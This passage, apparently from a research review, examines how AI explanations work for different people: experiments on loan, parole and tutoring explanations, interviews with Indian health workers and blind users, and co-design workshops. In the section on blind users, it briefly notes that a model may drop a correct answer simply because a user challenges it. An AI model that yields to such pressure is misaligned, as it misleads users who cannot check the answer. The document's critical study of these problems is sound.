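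On average, students who opened the explanations found the hints more helpful, trusted them more and were keener to receive them again, but did not clearly learn more. They achieved 49% of the possible improvement on a test, compared with 45% for students without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Conati and colleagues used an eye tracker to measure how long people looked at the explanations. Among the 24 people who opened them, need for cognition accounted for about 28% of the variation in looking time. The study did not find that need for cognition changed the explanations' effect on learning or opinions, so this result is evidence about who uses explanations, not who benefits from them.

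The effect of need for cognition may depend on how a system presents its explanations. Conati and colleagues describe two studies of music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues. In the first, people had to open the explanations themselves, and the effect on their confidence in the playlists they built depended on their need for cognition. In the second, the explanations were always visible, and the researchers no longer found this difference. If this applies to lending, a notice that makes people click a link to see the reasons could favour those who enjoy detail, while one that prints the reasons on the first page may not.

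Conati and colleagues did find that the effects of explanations depended on two student characteristics. Students with low conscientiousness (a personality trait that includes diligence and self-control) tended to learn more with explanations, while highly conscientious students tended to learn less. Explanations also made the hints less confusing for strong readers but more confusing for weaker ones, perhaps because the explanations contained a lot of text.

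The result for conscientiousness could easily be a coincidence. If none of the 11 characteristics had a true effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is about 43%. The result for reading is stronger (p = 0.0016), but it was one of 99 combinations of 11 characteristics and nine ratings, and Conati and colleagues corrected only for the nine ratings. A p-value that small would appear by chance at least once in 99 independent tests about 15% of the time.

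The effect of reading ability is still worth testing in a larger experiment because there is a plausible reason for it. Researchers could recruit strong and weak readers and randomly assign readers in each group to a long or a short notice with the same essential facts. Conati and colleagues suggest that software might discourage some students from opening explanations that could confuse them. But a lender that owes every applicant a usable explanation would have to write a clearer one instead.

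### Preferences for different explanations

Need for cognition and conscientiousness are hard for a lender to observe, so it might instead ask people which explanation they like. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, randomly assigned 698 people in the US to one of six scenarios about a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis, a driving app or film recommendations. Each participant saw six styles of explanation and ranked them.

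Overall, participants ranked a complete list of reasons highest on every measure, including how understandable and trustworthy it was. In the loan scenario, however, they preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with an approved applicant. Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, this difference is good evidence that preferences depend on the kind of decision.

The evidence about different kinds of people is weaker. Participants with more education were more likely to find the complete list understandable. Other links between personal characteristics and preferences were indirect and very small. For instance, men were slightly more likely to describe themselves as rational decision-makers (standardised coefficient 0.19), and those who did were slightly more motivated to look for an explanation (0.07). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.013 standard deviations,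 too small to guide the design of a notice.

Rankings also can't show whether anyone understood the explanations, since a person who found all six confusing would still have to put one first. Some participants in the loan scenario preferred explanations that mentioned income or employment because they already believed these factors decide who gets a loan. An explanation could therefore be ranked first because it confirmed what the reader expected, even if the lender's model relied on something else.

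Ahn and colleagues recommend letting users choose between simple and detailed explanations. Researchers could test whether this helps by randomly giving some people the style they prefer and others a different one, then measuring how well each group understands the explanation. If the people who got their preferred style understood no more than the others, preference would be a poor guide to understanding.

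### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

Other research concerns explanations about fairness. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge and colleagues studied how explanations affect people's judgements of whether a system is fair. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues studied whether explanations make people's own decisions fairer.

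The researchers recruited 48 people in the US through an online panel, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The participants read profiles of parole candidates and decided whether to release each candidate. The profiles came from real criminal records, but the researchers copied each record across race and sex so that candidates in every group had the same criminal histories and rates of reoffending.

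Each participant made decisions in three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The order varied between participants. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers, so neither could help anyone identify who would reoffend.

For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, and between decisions about men and women, ignoring the direction of the difference. The last column of the table shows, for comparison, the average gap that luck alone would produce if a participant had a 60% chance of being right about each candidate. Accuracy was close to 60% in all three conditions.

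| Condition | Decisions per person | Usability (0–100) | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 75.8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 72.8 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and fairness chart | 32 | 65.2 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the fairness charts significantly reduced bias compared with decisions made alone. But the difference in the number of decisions could explain the whole reduction. With only four candidates from each group, an unbiased participant could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 from each group, gaps due to chance tend to be smaller. Absolute gaps caused the same problem in Veldanda's audit of language models.

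The researchers ran a simulation before the experiment and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions across conditions would not significantly affect the results. However, the observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and this is true in every condition. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would resolve the question.

The charts also appeared to make participants' parole denials more accurate. The share that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because when half the candidates go on to reoffend, anyone who is right more than half the time overall must also be right in more than half of their denials. The 45% may be so low because the calculation counted participants who denied parole to nobody as 0% correct. Denying nobody is more likely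 with eight decisions than with 32.

The fall in usability is easier to interpret, though the charts don't explain all of it. Usability fell by 3.0 points when participants received recommendations and by another 7.6 when they also received the charts. The condition with charts was also the longest, which may have made it more tiresome. Participants correctly identified how biased the AI was 65% of the time and whom it was biased against 60% of the time.

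The main results compare groups of decision subjects, not groups of recipients. Daish and colleagues balanced their participants by race and sex but reported results only for all participants combined. Even if the charts made decisions about parole candidates fairer, the results would not show whether Black and white participants understood the charts equally well or found them equally usable. With 24 people in each racial group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the groups.

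### Experiments with real decision subjects

Most of these participants had no personal stake in the explanation. They watched a game, read about an anonymous patient, judged a stranger's parole or imagined a retired woman who wanted a loan to renovate her home. The tutoring study is an exception, since the software told students why it had classified them as likely to learn less, but nothing serious depended on that classification.

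A personal stake could change the results in either direction. Someone who needs a loan may study a notice more carefully than a panel member paid a few pounds to take a survey, or may be too upset to take it in. If people in group B have fewer other ways to borrow, either reaction may be stronger among them. An experiment with volunteers could then find equal effects on both groups when the effects on real applicants would be unequal.

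Online panels are another difficulty because they reach people who are used to reading instructions on a screen. Xuan and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks. Ahn and colleagues excluded 141 of their 839 participants for leaving questions unanswered or at their default settings. These rules remove careless answers, but they may also remove the people a study of unequal understanding most needs to include, those who found the material too difficult.

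A lender could run a better experiment because it already sends thousands of notices. It could write two versions that both meet its legal duties and randomly choose which one each refused applicant receives. Before starting, it would name the one or two group comparisons it planned to make, such as first-time versus experienced borrowers, and the smallest difference that would lead it to change the notice. A short comprehension test would show how well each group understood each version, though applicants who agree to take it may differ from those who don't. The lender's records would cover all refused applicants, so it could also count how many in each group reported a genuine error, how many appealed, and how many reapplied and got the loan after receiving each version.

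## Field and interview studies with people most evaluations leave out

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of online panels. Reviews of explainable AI research suggest that this is typical of studies with people, and that most papers in the field involve no participants.

### Who takes part in studies of explanations

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of research and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read these 253 papers and concluded that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method with people.

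The true share is probably higher, because the search phrases didn't include "user study" and could have missed papers that used that term. Using a different search, Peters and Carman found 206 user studies published by July 2022 (*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, 2024). Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which had evaluated explanations with users.

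Many of the 128 studies were also weak tests. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and many used college students instead of the doctors, pilots or other specialists who would receive the explanations. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

Peters and Carman examined where participants came from in their 206 studies, 99 of which didn't name a country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 had participants only from countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), nine had participants only from other countries, and 11 had both. In 75 of the 107, the researchers drew at least one conclusion about "users" or "people" in general. Such conclusions were almost as common in studies with mixed samples (7 of 11) as in those with only WEIRD samples (63 of 87).

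Culture could affect which explanations people find satisfying. Peters and Carman cite psychological research in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs and character, while people in India, Korea and China more often referred to social roles, rules and circumstances. In a loan notice written in the first style, an applicant might read that the model is confident she won't repay. In the second style, she might read that the lender's rules require more savings for a loan of this size. None of the 206 studies compared the two styles, so the idea that they would suit different readers remains a hypothesis.

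Researchers also can't tell from a participant's country whether that person has a disability. In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations with users. Only one included people who reported a visual impairment, and it gave few details about them. Other studies may have included disabled people without asking about disability, but the researchers couldn't have known whether the explanations worked for those participants. The most common explanation methods were SHAP (33 studies) and LIME (30), which researchers usually present as charts.

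### A mock jaundice app in rural India

Community health workers in India visit families at home to give advice and basic care. They are usually local women with a high-school education and a few weeks of medical training. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 of them in Uttar Pradesh about an app that appeared to diagnose jaundice in newborn babies. The women averaged 14 years' experience. Thirteen had only a middle-school education, and most of the 35 had never heard of AI.

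The app was a mock-up with no AI behind it. Each woman photographed a life-size doll that the researchers had coloured yellow, and the app showed a prepared result of moderate or severe jaundice, followed by two explanations that imitated LIME and SHAP. Jaundice spreads down the body as it gets worse, so the explanations highlighted the hands and feet for a severe case, and the shoulders, arms, torso and legs for a moderate one. The women described their thoughts as they looked at each explanation and then answered questions about it.

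All of them struggled, and most thought the highlighted areas were the parts of the baby that had jaundice, when the highlights were supposed to show which parts had led the app to its prediction. The women knew jaundice affects the whole body, but when they discussed the display they said some parts had more of it than others. A loan applicant could make a similar mistake by reading the list of factors as a general verdict on what is wrong with her finances, rather than as a description of the model's calculation.

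The women had some reason to read the display as they did, because the researchers had based the highlights on a standard rule for judging jaundice by eye. The areas that mattered to the prediction were therefore also the ones where a health worker would look for symptoms. The difference between the two readings matters when a model relies on something else, such as a yellow blanket. But the doll was always yellow and the app always reported jaundice, so the study couldn't show whether workers who misread the display would miss such an error.

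Other misreadings were harder to foresee:

| Part of the display | Intended meaning | How one or more of the women read it |
|---|---|---|
| Grey face | The face counted against the prediction | The baby has darker skin |
| Dark outline around a yellow area | The edge of the area | Jaundice is trying to spread outwards |
| Three images labelled "moderate", "mild" and "severe" | The evidence for each possible result | A sick baby improves with medicine and then relapses |
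| Images of different sizes | A larger image means more confidence | Children of different ages |
| "95% confidence" | How sure the model is | A body temperature of 95°F |
| −0.000010 on a scale | A tiny negative contribution | 10 |

Only one of the 35 women could use the colour scales to make sense of the displays. Staff at a local partner organisation had warned the researchers that red signals danger in public health posters, so the team had removed red before the interviews. The women still interpreted the remaining colours by the same code, with green for safe and yellow for a warning. Okolo and colleagues later replaced the colours with circles, squares and written labels. A few women began to describe the circled areas as the ones that helped identify jaundice, but most still saw them as symptoms. They also tended not to read the labels until an interviewer asked them to.

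The women trusted the app as they would a thermometer. One said that a machine can never be wrong. When an explanation conflicted with what they expected, they doubted their own knowledge of jaundice instead of the app. One woman was more cautious because the closest Hindi word to "prediction" also means "prophecy". She took it to mean that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one.

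Despite their difficulties, the women strongly supported including explanations in the app. They hoped to learn more about diagnosis, and they expected parents to trust them more and take a result more seriously if the women could show how the app had reached it. Some of this enthusiasm may have been politeness, since a member of the partner organisation's staff was in the room. But the women also criticised the explanations freely. One called both displays very confusing and said the app should include explanations only if workers could understand them.

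### Later studies of health workers

Researchers have more recently turned from diagnostic displays to chatbots. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Wadhwa and colleagues in which Indian health workers received chatbot messages about fictional cases. The workers preferred stories to plain information, but the stories led them to rely on the chatbot uncritically when a case was ambiguous. A lender that chose its notice by asking applicants which version they liked best could have the same problem.

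The women who tried the jaundice app wanted to pass its explanations on to parents, which requires a different skill from understanding them. Sehgal and colleagues studied that skill in 20 health workers in rural Rajasthan. Someone playing a woman worried about family planning phoned each worker, who learned only afterwards that the call was part of the study. Most often, the workers did not address the caller's concern. They returned to health risks, contradicted her, promised unspecified help or listed contraceptive methods without explaining them.

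These calls didn't involve AI explanations, but they show why an evaluation of the jaundice app should include families as well as health workers. A worker could understand a display and still leave a family confused. The workers also tried a chatbot designed for practising such conversations, and several suggested playing its audio to family members. If they shared the jaundice app's explanations with parents in the same way, parents would receive explanations that nobody had tested with them.

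The calls were also a check on what workers said in interviews. Sehgal and colleagues cite a study of 146 health workers in Bihar who often named family pressure as a reason women reject advice. But when researchers asked how they would respond, the workers usually proposed talking about health benefits. An interviewer who asked only the first question would have overestimated how well they counsel.

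Records of real use are another check. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2025) deployed a WhatsApp chatbot that answers health workers' questions, then combined interviews with an analysis of its logs. An evaluator of the jaundice app could use logs to count how often workers open an explanation and to see what they ask next.

### Blind and low-vision users

There is very little research on explanations for blind people. Nwokoye, Peixoto and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research*, screened 727 papers and found four relevant ones. Choudhury (2026), in *The Perceptual Gap*, found five in leading publications on accessibility and human-computer interaction, and five more in other sources.

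Choudhury describes how common explanation formats exclude blind users. Phone apps that identify objects from a photo rely on image models, and researchers usually explain these models with a heat map that colours the most important parts of the picture. A blind person can see neither the heat map nor the picture. Another method, which displays fragments of images to show what the model recognised, has the same problem. Existing apps tend to give only a confidence percentage, which doesn't explain why the model identified the object as it did.

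Deaf people face a smaller gap when they use automatic captions, because explanations of audio models are often visual already. Some are spectrograms (images of sound frequencies over time), which most people can't read. But written explanations work well and are faster to take in than speech. People who are both deaf and blind still have few options.

Language is the most promising alternative to visual explanations for blind users because the same explanation can be printed, spoken or put into braille. But listening is slow, and many people don't have a braille display. A spoken description can also be wrong or dwell on irrelevant details.

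Whether a spoken or text explanation works as well for blind people as for sighted people depends on what else they know. A blind loan applicant can listen to her notice with a screen reader, software that reads text aloud. If the notice gives her balance as $4,000, she can check that against her bank statement. But if an app tells her that a can contains beans and that it recognised the label, she may have no way to check either claim.

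In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people in the US about how they deal with this problem. The participants strongly preferred explanations in the form of a conversation. One wanted a short description first, with the option to ask for more. Another liked being able to challenge an answer. In her example, she asks whether a shirt is really red, and the system apologises and corrects the colour to maroon.

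Sakib and colleagues see such exchanges as a way for users to contest the output. However, a model can change a correct answer simply because the user has questioned it, and the person asking about the shirt can't see which answer is right. The participants' other methods vary in how much they prove:

- One scans a product's barcode and compares the result with the app's description. This is a good check because the barcode doesn't depend on image recognition, but it works only for packaged goods.
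- Another takes three or four photos from different angles. Agreement between them makes a chance error less likely, but the model may make the same mistake each time.
- A third calls a human volunteer when the app gives unclear results about money or a document. This can settle the question, but at some cost to the user's independence.

The interviews also suggested that blind users may blame themselves for an app's mistakes. One participant attributed failures to poor lighting or holding the camera at the wrong distance. Sakib and colleagues call this a self-blame bias that protects the model from scrutiny. The participant may often have been right, since bad photos do produce bad results, and the interviews couldn't establish the cause of any particular error. But the user can't tell whether the photo or the model is at fault. Warning her when a photo is too dark would help, because she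 would then have more reason to suspect the model when no warning appeared.

Sakib and colleagues expect the problem to worsen with AI agents that carry out long tasks, because a blind user may not learn of an early mistake until the agent has sent a message or bought something. Their interviews were about identifying objects and getting help with decisions, so this is a prediction. All six participants already used AI tools and relied mainly on screen readers, so the results may not apply to people who have given up on AI tools or who read with magnification. Peixoto and colleagues included users with sight loss in a co-design session, but it was a small proof of concept.

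### Three ways to explain Austria's job-seeker algorithm

Interviews can also compare explanations. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people about an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use. It would have sorted job-seekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work. People with medium chances would have received regular support, people with high chances would have received less, and people with low chances would have been referred to another facility. The agency tested the system briefly in 2018 and later put it on hold because of legal objections.

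The algorithm compared each person with a standard group of young men with secondary education. It added or subtracted points for characteristics such as age, gender and citizenship, and counted care responsibilities only for women. An agency employee would have confirmed or corrected the result.

Schmude and colleagues explained this process with a flowchart about a fictional job-seeker called Hannah. Ten people read written comments on the flowchart, ten heard the researcher talk through it and could ask questions at any point, and ten clicked on parts of an interactive version to read more. Participants then judged three cases, explained in their own words how the algorithm would treat another case, and said why it would rank one job-seeker above another.

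To analyse the answers, the researchers used a framework from education by Wiggins and McTighe, who divide understanding into six facets. The loan notice can illustrate them:

| Facet | What the person does | Example with the loan notice |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Makes connections and generalises | "Income and savings both count, so a raise alone may not be enough." |
| Interpret | Makes the subject personal or uses an analogy | "It's like a landlord asking for a deposit." |
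| Apply | Uses the knowledge in a new situation | "Then my brother would probably be refused too." |
| Take perspective | Looks critically at the wider picture | "This suits people with regular salaries." |
| Empathise | Considers how others feel or what they value | "Someone who has just lost a job would find this crushing." |
| Self-reflect | Examines their own beliefs and knowledge | "I assumed it was my age, but I never checked." |

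No participant showed all six, but some combined up to four in a single answer. People who were looking for work tended to respond with empathy. One 51-year-old said he saw a 49-year-old job-seeker almost as himself, and argued that the man should already count as over 50, the age at which the agency gives extra support. People with no connection to the agency more often discussed the system with detachment.

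These six facets show how varied a person's thinking is better than how accurate it is. Someone could empathise with Hannah, compare her with a friend and reflect on their own prejudices while misunderstanding how the algorithm calculated her score. Schmude and colleagues also found it hard to separate understanding of the algorithm from knowledge of the employment system. An evaluator would therefore need to combine the facets with questions that have right answers.

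The written version caused more difficulties than the other two. A 24-year-old car mechanic who had read it said he found it easier when someone explained things and he could keep asking until he understood. He judged one of the algorithm's decisions fair because he had had the same opinion. A 26-year-old mechanic with the same level of education, who had received the spoken explanation, gave a much more detailed answer about the job market and the employee's possible inexperience.

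A contrast between two people can't show that speech works better. The groups also differed in ways that could explain some of the results. The spoken explanation was followed by more empathy, but three of the four people listed as job-seeking were in that group and none were in the written one. People in the spoken group also talked more, which gave them more chances to display each facet. Participants couldn't look back at the explanation while they answered, as a loan applicant could with a letter, so the study removed one of the main advantages of text.

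The results on education are mixed. Schmude and colleagues found no sign that people's background affected whether they could combine several facets, but less educated participants forgot more of the explanation and had more trouble using it. Only eight participants had no university degree, which is too few to determine whether education makes a difference.

### Whether some people contest decisions less

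Popoola and Sheppard cite Menon and colleagues' position paper for the claim that marginalised people challenge decisions less often, but the paper didn't measure this. The interview studies come closer to doing so, but they point to a different problem, which is that people don't recognise that they have grounds for a challenge.

The health workers in Uttar Pradesh doubted their own knowledge when the app surprised them, and the blind participant who blamed her photos had no reason to complain about the model. None of them was holding back a challenge they knew they could make. People who don't recognise an error need a better explanation or an independent way to check the output, while those who recognise it but expect the institution to ignore them may need an advocate or evidence that complaints succeed.

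In some of the interviews, people contested readily. The blind participants cross-checked products and questioned the system's answers. The 51-year-old job-seeker called the Austrian algorithm unfair because the human side was completely gone. But criticising a system in an interview is much easier than filing an appeal against an agency that controls one's benefits. None of these studies recorded formal challenges or compared marginalised people with others who had the same grounds to complain, so they can't show whether marginalised people contest less.

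### How interviews and tests can work together

Interviews are good at uncovering problems that nobody expected. Whoever writes a multiple-choice test has to think of the wrong answers in advance, and few people would have included a body temperature of 95°F. A test can also mark a misreading as correct. If it asked which parts of the baby most affected the app's result, a health worker who thought the highlights marked diseased areas would point to the same places as one who understood them. The difference became clear only when interviewers asked the women what the highlights meant.

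A small number of interviews can be enough to discover a common problem. If a share p of people misread something, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people will do so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A misreading that affects one person in ten has about a 97% chance of appearing in 35 interviews and a 47% chance in six. Measuring how common the misreading is takes far more people. If three of six blind participants blamed themselves for an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all blind users who do the same would run from about 12% to 88%, even if the six were a random sample.

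More interviews would reveal a gap between groups only if some were with a comparison group. All 35 health workers struggled with the jaundice displays, but most people might too. The UK panel members in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, most of whom had degrees, also did badly at recognising what an explanation left out. To find out whether the displays work less well for health workers in Uttar Pradesh, researchers would have to show the same displays to others, such as nurses in a city hospital.

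The flexibility that makes interviews useful also makes their results hard to count. Okolo and colleagues improved the displays as they went along, so the 35 women didn't all see the same ones. Some women changed their interpretation each time the interviewer asked about it, and others reached a partly correct one only with help.

Researchers who try to save money by collecting answers online lose some of these advantages. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), ten unsupervised participants compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts. The researchers excluded five of them because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonesty. With five questionnaires left, they ran no statistical tests. An interviewer in the room would have found it much easier to tell whether the answers were the participants' own.

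The two methods work best in sequence. After the interviews in Uttar Pradesh, a researcher could write a test question such as "The app did not highlight the baby's foot. Does this mean that the foot is free of jaundice?" The correct answer is no, and people who mistake the highlights for symptoms would probably get it wrong. For the loan notice, the question might be "Your account balance is at the top of the list. Does this mean that you would have received the loan with any higher balance?" The researcher could then ask enough people from both groups the same question about the same notice to measure the gap between them.

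## Co-designing explanations with the people who receive them

The health workers in Uttar Pradesh commented on the jaundice app's display, but the researchers decided how to change it. In co-design, the people who will receive explanations help make such decisions, including what an explanation should cover and how it should look.

Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues (2021), in *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency*, describe a method called CoFAIR (Co-designing Fair AI InteRactions). It begins with a series of workshops in which three to six people work on an equal footing with designers, and it ends with a test on a larger number of users. Their case study produced screens for examining whether a lender's decisions are fair, which is a different product from a refusal notice, but the steps would be much the same:

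| Step | What it produces | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose partners and recruit | Participants, and an organisation that knows them | The easiest people to recruit may not be the ones who most need better explanations |
| Teach | Enough knowledge to discuss the system | The teaching influences what people ask for |
| Find out what people need to know | A list of questions and problems | People can't name information they don't know exists |
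| Sketch and build | Drafts, on paper or as software | Designers take over, or the draft gives reasons the model can't supply |
| Test with participants and revise | A list of faults and a better version | Researchers mistake approval for understanding |
| Test with other people | Evidence about everyone else | Projects stop too early or test the wrong people |

### Choosing who takes part

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* proposes planning an explanation around three questions: who needs it, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. The possible recipients are developers, who want to debug the model; operators, such as doctors and bankers, who use its output; validators, such as auditors; and subjects, such as patients and customers.

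*Beyond Technocratic XAI* applies these questions to an imaginary hospital model that estimates whether a patient with chronic heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days. If the designers decide that the explanation is for the clinician, they might choose SHAP scores for the content and a ranked bar chart for the format, because clinicians have little time and are used to charts. But this decision excludes the patient and treats clinicians as a single group, although a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may need different things. Because the example is hypothetical, it provides no evidence that either doctor would understand the chart.

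A real project in Estonia had the same gap. The country's unemployment insurance fund uses a system called OTT to predict whether a newly unemployed person will find a job within 180 days. Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining It Your Way*, describe a one-day workshop in which five women who use OTT at work, two employment consultants and three case managers, designed explanations with the help of five researchers. The women cared a great deal about their clients, and one said she would not use a prediction in a meeting if she couldn't explain the reasons for it. But no job-seekers took part, so the group could only guess what clients would understand. Weitz and colleagues recommend including job-seekers in future.

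A partner organisation can help researchers reach people they would otherwise miss. In *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, Okolo (2023) advises working with local organisations, which know the community and can spot problems quickly. She also warns researchers to look for differences in power within a community, such as those linked to age, caste or gender. For example, a lender might ask a debt-advice charity to introduce it to first-time borrowers, but the staff might suggest only their most confident clients.

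Partners can also shape the sessions. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), the leaders of Kiva, a lending platform, preferred two one-hour workshops to a single longer one. Some organisations refuse to take part. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) contacted many care providers about a study of technology for older people, but none agreed. The researchers instead approached people in person at an apartment complex popular with retirees.

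Few people may attend a co-design session, even when researchers have a good partner organization. Peixoto and colleagues worked with the Canadian National Institute for the Blind (CNIB), and ten people with sight loss signed up for their online session. Four attended, and one of them left because of technical problems. Of the remaining three, two were blind and one had low vision and used a magnifier.

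Researchers sometimes exclude people deliberately. *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022), a fuller account of the CoFAIR workshops with bank staff, reports that the researchers did not accept anyone with a severe visual or hearing impairment because the online sessions would have been difficult to adapt. The participants could not represent a blind colleague's experience of the screens, however much influence they had.

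Organisers also have to decide whether to mix groups. CoFAIR recommends separate workshops for people with different backgrounds or tasks. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite approach at Geneva University Hospitals. The project recruited 31 people for six linked workshops, and each discussion group included people in different roles. Mixed groups can look for solutions that patients accept and developers can build. But only six of the 31 were patients, carers or parents, so staff could easily outvote them. Separate workshops also make it easier to see which group asked for what.

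### Teaching participants about the system

*Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026) argues that participants need resources for reasoning about AI, not just a proposal to react to. It also warns against treating researchers' examples as the only possible designs. These aims conflict because almost anything that helps people think about a system also suggests which aspects of it to consider.

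Participants in the Estonian workshop needed some teaching even though they used OTT every day. One said she knew what she wanted to see but found it hard to give an example. The researchers offered five terms to start the discussion: explainability, trust, fairness, control and ethics. People then talked more readily, but about topics the researchers had chosen. The participants had no strong opinions about fairness and might not have mentioned it unprompted.

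The first workshop in Geneva had no technical introduction, so that people would begin with their own concerns. Of the 29 people who answered a questionnaire, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but the group still produced 275 comments. In the third workshop, participants rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five situations, from a public chatbot to treatment recommendations. They repeated the ratings in the fourth workshop after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits.

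The briefing did not change the ratings much. This suggests that people's demands did not come simply from unfamiliarity with the technology, though 20 minutes may be too short to change anyone's mind. A longer course might have more effect, but it would also make the participants less like the patients who will receive the explanations.

### Finding out what people need to know

In a 2024 study, Schmude and colleagues let people ask questions about a system before anyone suggested what to ask. Twelve participants considered the Austrian job-seeker algorithm from the researchers' earlier study, and another twelve considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people's health. The participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers. Each had to vote on whether to introduce the system.

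Before voting, participants had 30 minutes to ask a researcher anything they liked. For the first 15 minutes, they came up with their own questions. For the rest, they could also consult a list of questions that AI practitioners had helped create. The researcher answered aloud from prepared information.

Participants asked almost 400 questions. About 40% concerned the system's purpose or its use in practice, rather than its data or inner workings. People wanted to know why an agency would introduce it, who was responsible and how to correct mistakes. One job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal. The share of questions about purpose and use might have been higher without the practitioners' list, since participants asked many of the technical questions only after seeing it.

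Schmude and colleagues organised the questions into a question bank that other designers can use. A lender could check its refusal notice against the question bank and find that the notice's list of factors answers only one kind of question. The applicant may also want to know who made the decision and what she can do if her file is wrong.

The questions people asked depended heavily on the system. Of the 31 questions about which personal characteristics a system used, 28 were about the job-seeker algorithm. Of the 31 questions about how to operate a system, 30 were about the wristband, such as whether people could shower with it on. A lender should therefore treat the question bank as a starting point and ask borrowers for their own questions.

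After the session, nine participants were more confident in their decision, but only four felt they understood the system better, and six felt they understood it less. One said that talking about the system had made them realise they didn't understand it. The lower ratings may be a sign of learning, because people who discover a gap in their knowledge may rate their understanding lower even though they know more than before. The study did not test what participants knew, so it can't show whether this happened.

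Inviting questions works less well for people who don't know what to ask. Several participants sensed that something was missing but couldn't say what. Others wanted someone else's opinion, and one asked how the researcher would have voted.

Concrete cases can help people say what they need from an explanation. In the first CoFAIR workshops, 12 members of the public in the US, the UK and Japan discussed four fictional loan applications. In the English version, Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score, was approved for a small loan to buy a used car. Jennifer Clary, whose details were very similar, was refused. Sadia Mohammed, who had a part-time job, a low income and a low credit score, was also refused, while Kwame Odejima was approved despite an application that looked riskier. Participants said whether each outcome was fair and what else they would need to know to judge it.

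People can ask what Benson had that Clary lacked without having heard of counterfactual explanations. But the cases still influenced the discussion, because the researchers had designed Clary's refusal to look blatantly unfair. A lender that wanted to know what people ask about an ordinary refusal would need to include some less suspicious examples.

### Turning needs into prototypes

Participants have less influence on a design if they only describe what they want and designers draw it. Stumpf and colleagues found that people are often too timid to sketch, and holding the workshops online because of the pandemic made sketching even harder. In the three weeks between the first and second workshops, the researchers turned participants' requests for information into clickable screens. Participants therefore influenced what the screens contained more than how they looked.

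In Estonia, the participants made the prototypes themselves. In the morning they invented two personas, typical colleagues called Mary and Melissa, and described their working day and the problems they faced. In the afternoon, two small groups designed explanations on paper, commented on each other's designs and revised them. Weitz and colleagues thought this work required one researcher per participant.

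Both groups designed a pop-up window that explained a factor in words and suggested what the client could do about it. They preferred text because their software already showed so many charts and they could copy text into a client's action plan. In one of their examples, the explanation is that a client who lives in a rural area and has no driving licence can reach fewer workplaces.

OTT may not be able to supply that reason. A feature attribution could show that the missing licence lowered the prediction, but not that distance from workplaces was the cause. A faithful explanation would describe the model's calculation, but the participants had written a plausible explanation of unemployment. If the developers used the sentence anyway, a client might pay for driving lessons for a reason that came from the designers' general knowledge. The workshop postponed the question of what the developers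 could build.

Peixoto and colleagues created their persona, Caroline, with CNIB experts, some of whom had sight loss. Caroline is a 45-year-old traffic manager who has been blind since birth and uses a screen reader. The researchers then built a working prototype that predicts traffic flow and offers simplified and detailed versions of LIME and SHAP explanations.

Six accessibility experts reviewed it and recommended adding a written description to each chart. The researchers also removed a misleading "negative" label from a chart with no negative values, and added keyboard navigation and sounds to another. But they had chosen the traffic scenario by randomly combining categories of AI system, and had selected LIME and SHAP because both are widely used. The three users joined too late to suggest starting with something other than a chart.

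*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) notes that critics have faulted AI co-design projects for holding a single session to collect feedback on the designers' own drafts. The session with the three users fits this description. The Estonian workshop also lasted only a day, but its participants chose the problem and drew the solution.

### Preference and understanding

The three users agreed that the detailed explanations contained more information but the simplified ones gave a better overall understanding. This was the users' opinion, because the researchers asked open questions and did not score the answers.

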